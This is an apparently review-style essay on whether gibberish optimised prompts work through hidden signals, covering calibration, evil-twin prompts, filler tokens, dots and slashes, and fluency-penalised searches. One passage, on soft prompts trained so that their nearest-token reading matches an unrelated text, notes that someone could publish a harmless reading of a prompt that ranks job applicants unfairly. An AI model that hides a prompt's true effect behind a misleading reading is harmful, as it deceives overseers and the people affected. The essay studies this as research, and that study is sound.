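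In real models, the bias can be large. Without demonstrations, calibration raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 43.9% to 73.9% on news topics and from 71.6% to 75.8% on film reviews. Accuracy stayed at 57.8% on a test of whether one sentence implies another. Gibberish also works in place of "N/A". Calibrating with random keystrokes beginning "dasjhas" in place of the review raised accuracy on film reviews from 66.5% to 79.3%, compared with 74.2% for "N/A".

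A small gain from this method doesn't prove that the bias is small, because "N/A" is not always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. If both the question and the sentence are "N/A", they match, and the model leans towards "entailment", so calibration introduces a new bias.

Some prompts seem to work better than others partly because of how they affect the model's preference among label words. Zhao and colleagues tried 15 formats for the film-review prompt, and calibration raised the average accuracy and narrowed the differences in accuracy between formats. Work on FluentPrompt, a method that searches for fluent prompts, also found that effective prompts tend to even out this preference.

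Diao and colleagues could have checked whether a learned prompt only adds a constant to the score of one answer by calibrating the model with both the handwritten and the learned prompts. A prompt that did only that would then lose its advantage. In one of their largest gains, Davinci's accuracy on judging whether a sentence answers a question rose by 28.2 points, from 22 points below chance to 6.2 points above it. If the two classes are equally common, a prompt that made Davinci give the same answer every time would reach chance, so a constant shift could account for 22 of the 28.2 points.

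### Keywords, filler and the last token

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina and colleagues examined which tokens in an optimised prompt matter. They used six models from the Pythia and OLMo families, with 1 to 12 billion weights. They recorded how each model continued fragments of Wikipedia sentences, then searched for a ten-token prompt that would make the model write exactly the same continuation. Their most detailed results come from 208 prompts for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights.

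One of these prompts contains the word "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark. The model continues it with "The film is a mess, but it's a mess that's worth seeing." Another ends with "Somerset where", and the model continues it with "he was arrested and imprisoned in the Tower of London".

As these examples suggest, the last token matters most. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that deleting or replacing it almost always changed the continuation drastically. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur in Pythia's training text, but the last token and the first token of the continuation appear side by side there about as often as a pair from a normal sentence.

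Some of the other tokens had no effect on the continuation. When the researchers deleted tokens one by one for as long as the continuation stayed the same, 73.2% of the prompts lost at least one token, and those prompts lost 2.6 of their ten on average. That is about a fifth of all the tokens. The search had to fill ten slots even when fewer tokens would have produced the same continuation. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and the like made up 46.6% of the deleted tokens but only 24.1% of those that stayed. The share of prompts that could lose a token was 86% for the largest Pythia model but only 27% for the one instruction-tuned model.

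Next, they replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common tokens. For 76.4% of the tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged, and the median number of substitutes was 15. The paper calls tokens with many substitutes, often unrelated to one another, "filler". Unlike the deleted tokens, filler can't be removed without changing the continuation. Tokens with few substitutes are called "keywords", and their substitutes tend to be related in meaning. For example, "Irish" could replace "Ireland", and "Iran" could replace "Tehran".

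Sometimes replacing a keyword changed the continuation in a sensible way. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one garbled prompt, the model wrote about the largest city in Canada instead of the largest city in Arizona. So the keywords seem to keep their ordinary meanings, much like those in Duan and colleagues' unreadable strings.

The order of the tokens matters, so the prompts are more than lists of keywords. Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled all the tokens except the last and measured how similar the new continuation was to the old one, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average was 0.06. They suspect that shuffling breaks up words and short phrases, but their evidence for this is thin. Among neighbouring pairs of tokens that occur in the training text in either order, 60.5% were more common in the order the prompt used, compared with about 50% by chance. Natural prompts are also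 sensitive to order. Shuffling them in the same way, after deleting their unneeded tokens, gave an average similarity of 0.03.

The experts who picked out the influential tokens were the paper's four authors, who saw both the prompt and its continuation. The tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 substitutes, while the rest had a median of 35 according to the appendix, or 15 according to the main text. On a sample of 50 tokens, all four agreed 63.3% of the time. People can therefore often see why a garbled prompt worked once they know what it produced, which is easier than predicting the output from the prompt.

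Only some of this applies to the prompts Diao and colleagues found. A search for one particular continuation would favour words related to it, but their search used only labels. Their prompts also come before the input, so the last word of the prompt is not next to the answer. Usually, a template such as "It was" comes right before the answer. The finding about unneeded tokens is more likely to apply, because their search also had a fixed number of slots, usually 50.

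### Deleting a token and replacing it

The finding that a fifth of the tokens can be removed seems to contradict the original work on evil twins. In that work, Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens with an unknown-word marker, and this generally degraded the twins more than it degraded natural prompts.

Rakotonirina and colleagues checked whether the most likely continuation stayed the same, while Melamed and colleagues measured changes in the probabilities of many responses. If a deletion lowers the probability of the most likely next word from 0.9 to 0.5, the continuation may stay the same even though the probabilities have changed a lot. Inserting an unknown-word marker can also disrupt the response in a way that a deletion does not. Melamed and colleagues tested only the first six positions.

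Both groups also found that natural text has more redundancy than optimised prompts. An optimised prompt can contain a few useless tokens, but it depends more on the rest than natural text does. When Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted tokens from the original Wikipedia fragments, more than 99.5% of the fragments could lose some, and on average they lost 61% of their tokens. However, the fragments were about four times as long as the optimised prompts, so they had more to spare.

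### Activations and layers

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) made evil twins for 17 open models with up to 3 billion weights. They also trained a small model on children's stories, with a vocabulary of whole words, so that its twins would be easier to read. They deleted one token at a time and measured the change in the output, using the same distance as in the earlier work.

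In the story model, the sentence "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." has a twin that begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw". Deleting the twin's full stop changed the output by 16.23, deleting "Bee" changed it by 2.75, and deleting any other word changed it by at most 0.74. The full stop was also the most influential token in the original, at 14.80, followed by "Tom" at 7.65. Most of the twin's words matter little even by the stricter measure, which suggests that the unknown-word marker caused some of the damage in the earlier experiment.

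Nouns were the largest group among the influential tokens, but in models without instruction tuning, the single most influential token was most often punctuation. Natural prompts showed a similar pattern. The influence of punctuation makes sense, because a full stop at the end of a prompt indicates that a new sentence comes next.

The twins also contained rarer tokens than natural prompts. Melamed, McCabe and Huang suggest that models have learned less about rare tokens, which may give the search a stronger signal. A simpler possible explanation is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that starts from arbitrary tokens and has no reward for common ones will end up with many rare ones. Rare tokens aren't essential to meaningless prompts in general, because Diao and colleagues' prompts consist of common words like "time", "people" and "go".

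The best evidence that optimised prompts are special is that a simple classifier can tell them from natural ones using a few of the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes. At each layer, the researchers chose the activations at the last token that differed most, on average, between the two kinds of prompt. A similar classifier did little better than guessing at telling natural prompts from random ones, so the first classifier was not just detecting gibberish. But it used only the last token, so it may have detected unusual endings, such as the question mark, closing bracket and full stop that end one twin. Setting the chosen activations to zero changed the model's output much more than setting random ones to zero, so the model does use them. But the change was generally about as large for natural prompts as for the twins, so the twins don't seem to depend on these activations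 in any special way.

They also converted each layer's output into probabilities for the next token to see where a twin and its original differ. In instruction-tuned models from several families, the two sets of probabilities were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. In models without instruction tuning, they differed more from the start. The convergence at the end was inevitable because the study kept only twins whose output resembled the original's. The gap in the middle suggests that a model can reach similar outputs through partly different computations. This would be the case if the twin carried a hidden signal, but two ordinary paraphrases might also differ in the middle layers.

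### Rows of slashes before the question

Meaningless text can also improve a model's answers. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) put a row of slashes between the system prompt (the general instructions that come first) and a maths problem. All six models they tested improved, by an average of 1.3 percentage points on the 500 problems in MATH-500 and 2.7 points on the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 contest.

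Their explanation starts with attention, the step in which a model updates each token's vector using the other tokens. The result is a weighted average with weights that add up to 1, so any added text takes weight away from the original text. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) describes this for soft prompts placed before an input, and the same arithmetic holds for real tokens:

$$o_i' = \Big(1-\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\Big)\,o_i + \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

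Here o_i is the original result for token i, v_j is the vector that added token j contributes, and α_ij is the weight on that vector. If 50 identical slashes together take 10% of the weight, the new result is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the slash vector. The weights depend on the input, so a fixed prompt can do more than add the same constant to every answer.

Shi and colleagues found that this change left fewer first-layer activations close to zero. They think this helps because digits, operators and conjunctions, which matter in maths, have many activations near zero. To test this, they removed the slashes and pushed the near-zero activations away from zero directly. On MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B solved 43.0% of the problems normally, 44.9% with slashes and 45.8% with edited activations. This supports their account, but the editing method has its own settings, and it lowered accuracy when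 they were badly chosen. Some other well-tuned disturbance might also gain two or three points.

The effect of the slashes is fragile. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500:

| Inserted text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.4% |
| Slashes between the system prompt and the question | 75.0% |
| Slashes before the system prompt | 69.6% |
| Slashes at a random place | 51.2% |
| Slashes at the end | 0.0% |
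| Question marks, in the best position for slashes | 69.6% |

When the slashes came at the end, the model simply repeated them. When comparing symbols, Shi and colleagues also tried various lengths and reported the best one for each symbol. A gain of 2.6 points is 13 problems out of 500, and some of it may come from choosing the best result, as with Lu and colleagues' random strings.

Repeating the word "he" 55 times also helped, but random sentences did not. According to Shi and colleagues, identical tokens push every vector in nearly the same direction, while a varied sentence adds meaning that interferes. Diao and colleagues' prompts contain many different words, which makes them more like the varied sentence, so this mechanism explains them poorly.

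### Dots after the question

Filler that comes after the question may work by a different mechanism. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked large models to answer without writing out any reasoning. DeepSeek V3 correctly answered 54% of questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", and about 72% when a few hundred dots stood between the question and the answer. On small systems of equations, its accuracy rose from 31.1% to 61.0%. Counting from 1 or going through the alphabet helped about as much as dots, while scrambled numbers or letters helped less. However, Qwen 3 480B did not improve at addition.

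The dots give the model more positions at which to calculate. When Brauer and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3 questions that required adding two facts, they could read the first fact from the model's activations at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum just before the answer. To check that the model used these activations, they copied the activations at the dots from one question and inserted them while the model answered another. The first question's answer typically rose from the 96th most likely next token to the 11th, and in 13% of cases the model gave that answer.

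This is the clearest case of useful information that a reader can't see in the text. The model computes that information from each new question. The dots don't contain it, and "1 2 3 4 5" would work just as well. In a non-robust feature, the particular pattern does matter, because a network can learn to recognise cats from it.

Dots placed before the question did not help on these tasks. Models like DeepSeek and GPT-3 process text from left to right, so their computation at an early token can't depend on a question that comes later. Slashes placed before the question did help in Shi and colleagues' experiments, but their models wrote out solutions to longer problems, and the gains were much smaller.

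A meaningless prompt's position also determines whether it could work like the dots. Lu and colleagues' random separators come between the input and the answer, so a model could use them for extra calculation before answering. Yet a typical random separator did worse than "Answer:", so extra calculation can't explain why the best ones worked well. Diao and colleagues' prompts come before the input, so GPT-3, which reads left to right, can't use them this way, though RoBERTa could because it reads in both directions.

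### What remains for a hidden signal

The most likely explanation for why Diao and colleagues' short prompts work on GPT-3 is therefore that they correct the model's preference for some label words over others. Chance in the search may also have helped, and topical words could help the longer medical prompts work. These explanations don't rule out a hidden signal, because the attention formula allows a fixed prompt to change how a model responds to each input. But the findings that best fit such a signal, the twins' distinctive activations and their sensitivity to replaced tokens, come from prompts that imitate another text and may not apply to prompts selected for accuracy.

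To test this directly, researchers could first calibrate the model with the learned prompt and with a readable prompt selected in the same way. If the learned prompt still did better on new inputs, they could then delete its words one at a time. Premise 3 would gain support if the remaining advantage depended on particular words unrelated to the task, and if those words also helped other models. If almost any other words worked as well, the prompt would be useful without containing a signal.

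## Whether making prompts meaningful costs accuracy

Premise 4 of Diao and colleagues' argument is that requiring prompts to be meaningful may lower accuracy. A perfect search would never find a more accurate prompt under this restriction, but a real search might, because it covers only a tiny share of the possible prompts.

An example with invented numbers shows how restricting a search to sensible prompts can improve accuracy. Suppose the accuracies of all possible prompts, nearly all of them gibberish, follow a normal distribution with a mean of 55% and a standard deviation of 6 points. Those of sensible prompts follow one with a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 4 points. On average, the best of 160 random draws from the full set will be about 71% accurate, and the best of 160 sensible prompts about 76%. The full set contains the sensible prompts, but they are so rare that random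 draws will miss them. Accuracy varies more in the full set, so a large enough search of it will do as well as an equally large search of sensible prompts, but only after about two million draws each.

Diao and colleagues saw something similar when they varied the length of their prompts. A 75-word prompt can contain any 50-word prompt plus 25 more words, yet the 75-word prompts usually did worse than the 50-word ones on the two tasks they tried. As they let the search make more calls to the model, the gap narrowed until the longer prompts did about as well.

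A restriction can also limit overfitting if it excludes prompts that score well on a few training examples only by luck. Most experiments on this question required prompts to be fluent, meaning probable as text, which is a weaker requirement than making sense.

### FluentPrompt

Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, ran the comparison that Diao and colleagues left out, using the same search with and without a reward for fluency. Their method, FluentPrompt, looks for a prompt with a low "energy":

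$$\mathcal{E}(e) = -\lambda_{\text{task}} \log p(y \mid e, x) \;-\; \lambda_{\text{fluency}} \log p(e)$$

Here e is the list of token vectors in the prompt, x is an input with label y, and the two weights λ add up to 1. The first term is low when the prompt makes the correct label word likely, and the second is low when the language model assigns the prompt itself a high probability.

The search uses Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that adds random noise to gradient descent:

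$$e^{i} = \mathrm{Proj}\big[\,e^{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla\mathcal{E}(e^{i-1}) + \sqrt{2\eta\beta_i}\;\xi\,\big]$$

η is the step size, and ξ is the noise, whose strength β shrinks from 1 to 0.0001 during the run. "Proj" replaces each vector with the vector of the nearest real token, so the prompt is always text that someone could type. The noise made the prompts more varied but had no consistent effect on their accuracy.

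The model was GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million weights. These are the average accuracies with ten-token prompts:

| Task | No learned prompt | Search without the fluency term | Search with the fluency term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 66.5% | 87.6% | 88.9% |
| Product reviews | 75.8% | 75.3% | 86.4% |
| News topics | 49.7% | 74.6% | 76.4% |

The more fluent prompts were more accurate on all three tasks, the opposite of what premise 4 predicts. The largest gain, on product reviews, is the least informative, because there the fluency term fixed a search that had evidently failed. Without the term, the ten-token search did worse than no prompt at all, although the same kind of search had found a five-token gibberish prompt that reached 82.2%. The other two gains are 1.3 and 1.9 points, and part of them may come from tuning, because Shi and colleagues tried five weights for the fluency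 term and reported the best one, 0.003.

The "fluent" prompts in this comparison were also not very fluent, so the experiment mostly compares very strange prompts with somewhat less strange ones. Their average log perplexity was between 9.9 and 10.4, or a perplexity of roughly 19,000 to 34,000. A model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 50,000. Prompts optimised without the fluency term had perplexities between 900,000 and 3.4 million.

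Some of the five-token prompts were much more fluent. For film reviews, 'Kubrick, "The Shining' had a perplexity of 13.1 and reached 87.5% accuracy, almost the same as the 87.6% for a gibberish prompt with a perplexity above a million. The Kubrick prompt is on topic, but it only names a director and one of his films. It contains no instruction, and a reader could not guess that it helps to sort good reviews from bad ones. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they found no prompts that state the task, perhaps because GPT-2 Large has had no instruction tuning. The most fluent prompt they print is part of a web address, "pmwiki.php/main/Superhero", with a perplexity of 2.4. With it, the model classified 65.0% of news articles correctly, compared with 69.3% with gibberish.

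Shi and colleagues also found that prompts tended to be more accurate the more evenly they made the model divide its probability among the label words when there was no real input. The rank correlations were 0.61, 0.75 and 0.43 on the three tasks. This fits the role of calibration in other prompts. An existing calibration method with no learned prompt reached 85.6% accuracy on film reviews, a gain of 19 points, compared with 22 for the best search. On product reviews, it gained only 0.4 points.

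The effective prompts were also related to the topic. When GPT-3 continued the ten best film-review prompts, the continuations contained an average of 23.4 words from a short list that included "movie" and "director", compared with 1.3 for random sentences. The random sentences were also far less accurate as prompts, but they did not come from the search, so this does not show that relevant prompts are more accurate than irrelevant ones selected in the same way.

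### Other searches with a fluency term

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) repeated the comparison on the same model with another gradient-based search, PEZ. At each step, PEZ rounds a soft prompt to the nearest real tokens, computes the gradient for the rounded version, and uses that gradient to update the soft prompt. The paper reports practically the same accuracy on film reviews with and without the fluency term. The fluent prompts did slightly better on four other models, but each difference was within the margin of error.

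Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, got a different result with RLPrompt, the reinforcement-learning method of Deng and colleagues. When they added a perplexity penalty to the search for film-review prompts for DistilGPT2, a very small model, accuracy dropped by about ten points. Deng and colleagues had tested a stricter constraint on their review-rewriting task, limiting which tokens their prompt-writing model could choose. The score below measures how well the rewritten reviews kept the original content.

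| Search | Task | Without the constraint | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZ | Film reviews | 88.1% | 88.1% |
| PEZ, two examples per class | News topics | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| PEZ, four examples per class | News topics | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| RLPrompt (Patel and colleagues), 5 tokens | Film reviews | 81% | 71% |
| RLPrompt (Patel and colleagues), 15 tokens | Film reviews | 78% | 69% |
| RLPrompt (Deng and colleagues) | Rewriting reviews, content score | 72.1 | 52.4 |

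If fluency helps by limiting overfitting, it should help most when there are the fewest examples. The two news results fit this pattern, but both gains are smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements.

The result from Deng and colleagues is the strongest support for premise 4, because their constraint did produce fluent prompts, reducing the average perplexity from 254,000 to 82. One of the fluent prompts was "I love my life (", while a typical unconstrained one was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Yet three handwritten prompts for the same model averaged 64.2 for content, well above the fluent prompts from the search. Given how much the three varied, the best must have scored at least 68, within about four points of the unconstrained prompts. The comparison isn't exact, because the handwritten prompts did not have to fit into five tokens, but it suggests that better fluent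 prompts existed and that much of the 20-point loss came from the search failing to find them. A weak search may also explain why a fluency penalty made the evil twins of Melamed and colleagues less faithful to their original prompts.

The loss of accuracy that Patel and colleagues found is weak evidence about the effect of meaning, because their penalty did not produce meaningful prompts. With five tokens, "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" became "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". With 15 tokens, the search lowered perplexity mainly by repeating "Site", "Manager" and "State". Repetition is an easy way to satisfy a fluency penalty, because a word that has just occurred several times is likely to occur again. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found the same problem in text written by newer models. Among its examples, a repetitive passage had one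 of the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed sentence with "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest.

### Sampling plausible prompts

In *BayesPrompt*, Nando Tezoh and colleagues try to avoid gibberish by changing what the search looks for. Instead of maximising P(a | q), the probability of an answer a given a prompt q, they sample prompts from the posterior distribution

$$P(q \mid a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid q)\,P(q)$$

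where P(q), the prior, is how probable the prompt is as text. Suppose a gibberish string makes the answer 90% likely and a real question makes it 20% likely, but the probabilities of the two as text are 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻¹². The gibberish wins on the first measure by a factor of 4.5. On the second, the real question wins by a factor of about 2 × 10²⁷.

To draw samples, they use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. At each step, it proposes to replace, insert or delete a token, and accepts the new prompt q′ with probability

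$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{P(a, q')\,Q(q \mid q')}{P(a, q)\,Q(q' \mid q)}\right)$$

Here Q is the probability of proposing each move. The algorithm usually accepts improvements and sometimes accepts a worse prompt, which helps it escape dead ends. It starts from a question written by a second model, which Nando Tezoh and colleagues trained to read an answer and produce a question backwards.

They tested the method on 371 trivia answers with a small Llama model. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the search behind the evil twins, found unreadable strings that made the model more confident of the answer than the real questions did. The sampled questions were the most fluent but made the model slightly less confident than the real questions did. An AI judge picked the sampled question as the most plausible in 329 cases, compared with 42 for three rival methods combined. However, the judge was instructed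 to consider naturalness and non-English characters, so unreadable strings were likely to lose.

The other methods in that comparison started from random tokens. When GCG used the same prior and starting questions as the sampler, it nearly matched the sampler's fluency and confidence, so a good starting point may account for much of the improvement. The sampled questions don't always make sense. One, for an answer about the two sides in the First World War, was "was the and fought in ww1 together too?"

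The Bayesian formula also suggests how much weight fluency should have in a classification task. With n labelled examples, the quantity to minimise is, apart from a constant,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P(y_i \mid x_i, q) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\log P(q)$$

so the prior counts for less as the number of examples grows. FluentPrompt's weights, 0.997 and 0.003, correspond to about 330 examples. With the 32 examples that Diao and colleagues had for a task with two classes, the fluency term would weigh about ten times as much.

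But how good that advice is depends on how good the prior is. In BayesPrompt, each answer came from a real English question, so it was reasonable to favour strings that look like English questions. For classifying film reviews, we don't know in advance that the best prompt looks like ordinary English, and assuming it does would mean assuming that premise 4 is wrong. Nando Tezoh and colleagues did not measure accuracy on a classification task, so their results can't settle the question.

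### Fluency and human ratings

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) tested whether a fluency penalty helps a search avoid dead ends. The search looked for short texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the model Gemma 2 2B. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many separate features. One feature, for example, responds to text about magnets.

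The researchers added fluency penalties of four strengths to GCG and tried them on 50 features, most of them difficult. Stronger penalties led to weaker activation. Three raters, including one of the researchers, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 to 5 on how clearly each prompt showed what the feature responds to. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to these ratings.

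Prompts from ADAPT, the researchers' own search method, did get significantly higher ratings. ADAPT starts with text that the model finds likely, develops several groups of prompts separately, and applies most of its fluency penalty late in the search. Its prompts also activated the feature more strongly than GCG's in 70.4% of 486 cases. Even among plain GCG's prompts, those that activated the feature more strongly tended to be easier to interpret (correlation 0.645). In this setting, gibberish was often a sign that the search had not worked very well, and a better search produced clearer prompts without weakening the activation.

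The finding may not apply to prompts for classification. Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce features that people can interpret, so the text that best activates a feature is likely to make sense. But no one designed how a prompt affects a model's accuracy on film reviews to be understandable.

### Soft prompts with a misleading reading

A prompt can look meaningful without its apparent meaning having anything to do with what it does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed this with soft prompts, which people often try to read by replacing each vector with the nearest token. They trained soft prompts to do a task while staying close to a text of their choice:

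$$\ell(p) + \gamma\,\frac{\lVert p - e(\text{text}) \rVert^2}{L}$$

Here ℓ(p) is the loss of the soft prompt p on the task, e(text) is the list of token vectors for the chosen text, L is the text's length, and γ sets how strongly the prompt must resemble that text.

The experiments used GPT-2 Large, five classification tasks and 62 texts unrelated to those tasks. Some texts were instructions for other tasks, and the rest were random passages, including computer code. On average, the constrained soft prompts were between 0.6% and 2.3% less accurate than unconstrained ones. In four of the five tasks, the nearest tokens matched the chosen text almost perfectly. One prompt classified 89.2% of news articles correctly, although its nearest tokens formed an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. On film reviews, the loss in accuracy shrank from 1.2% with the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2%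 with the largest.

This is possible because every vector in the region around a token rounds to that token. Training can therefore move a vector to wherever it helps within that region without changing the reading. Khashabi and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by publishing a harmless reading of a soft prompt that ranks job applicants unfairly.

A hard prompt can't hide information in this way, because the model receives exactly the tokens that a person reads. So the experiment doesn't test whether making a hard prompt meaningful reduces its accuracy. It does show that a search over soft vectors that rewards both accuracy and readability may satisfy the two separately. FluentPrompt and PEZ avoid this by evaluating real tokens at every step. A hard prompt's words may still mislead readers about its effect, as the Kubrick prompt's do.

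There may be better ways to read soft prompts. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (2024) had LLaMA2 describe soft prompts in words, using the prompts' internal activations. The descriptions matched the task better as the prompts became more accurate during training, which doesn't look like a trade-off between performance and interpretability. But a barely trained prompt contains little to describe, so accuracy and description quality should rise together at first. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that no one had yet built a dedicated model that reliably translates soft prompts into fluent text.

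### Relevance to the task

Requiring prompts to be relevant would test premise 4 more directly than requiring them to be fluent. Khashabi and colleagues came close to this when they repeated their experiment with correct descriptions of each task in place of the unrelated texts. The soft prompts lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average, compared with about 1.4% for the unrelated texts. True descriptions therefore did no better than irrelevant ones, and both losses were small. But these were still soft prompts, so the model never received the descriptions as written.

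Shi and colleagues tested a version of FluentPrompt that searches for hard prompts without using labels. They replaced the reward for correct answers with one for balance, which favoured prompts that made the model use the label words equally often, and one for relevance, which favoured prompts that made the text of the reviews or articles more probable. This version reached 88.2% accuracy on film reviews and 85.3% on product reviews, about one point below the search that used labels. On news topics, it reached 68.0%, more than eight points below. Because the search used both rewards together, the experiment doesn't show how much relevance contributed. A prompt can also make film reviews more probable without describing how to judge them.

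Batorski and colleagues instead made prompts irrelevant by excluding words related to the task, but the relevant prompts in their comparison came from a different optimiser. None of these studies ran the same search for accurate hard prompts with and without a requirement that people find the prompts relevant. *Explaining Patterns in Data with Language Models via Interpretable Autoprompting* has a suitable measure for such a test, a human rating from 1 to 5 of how interpretable and accurate a prompt is as a description of the data.
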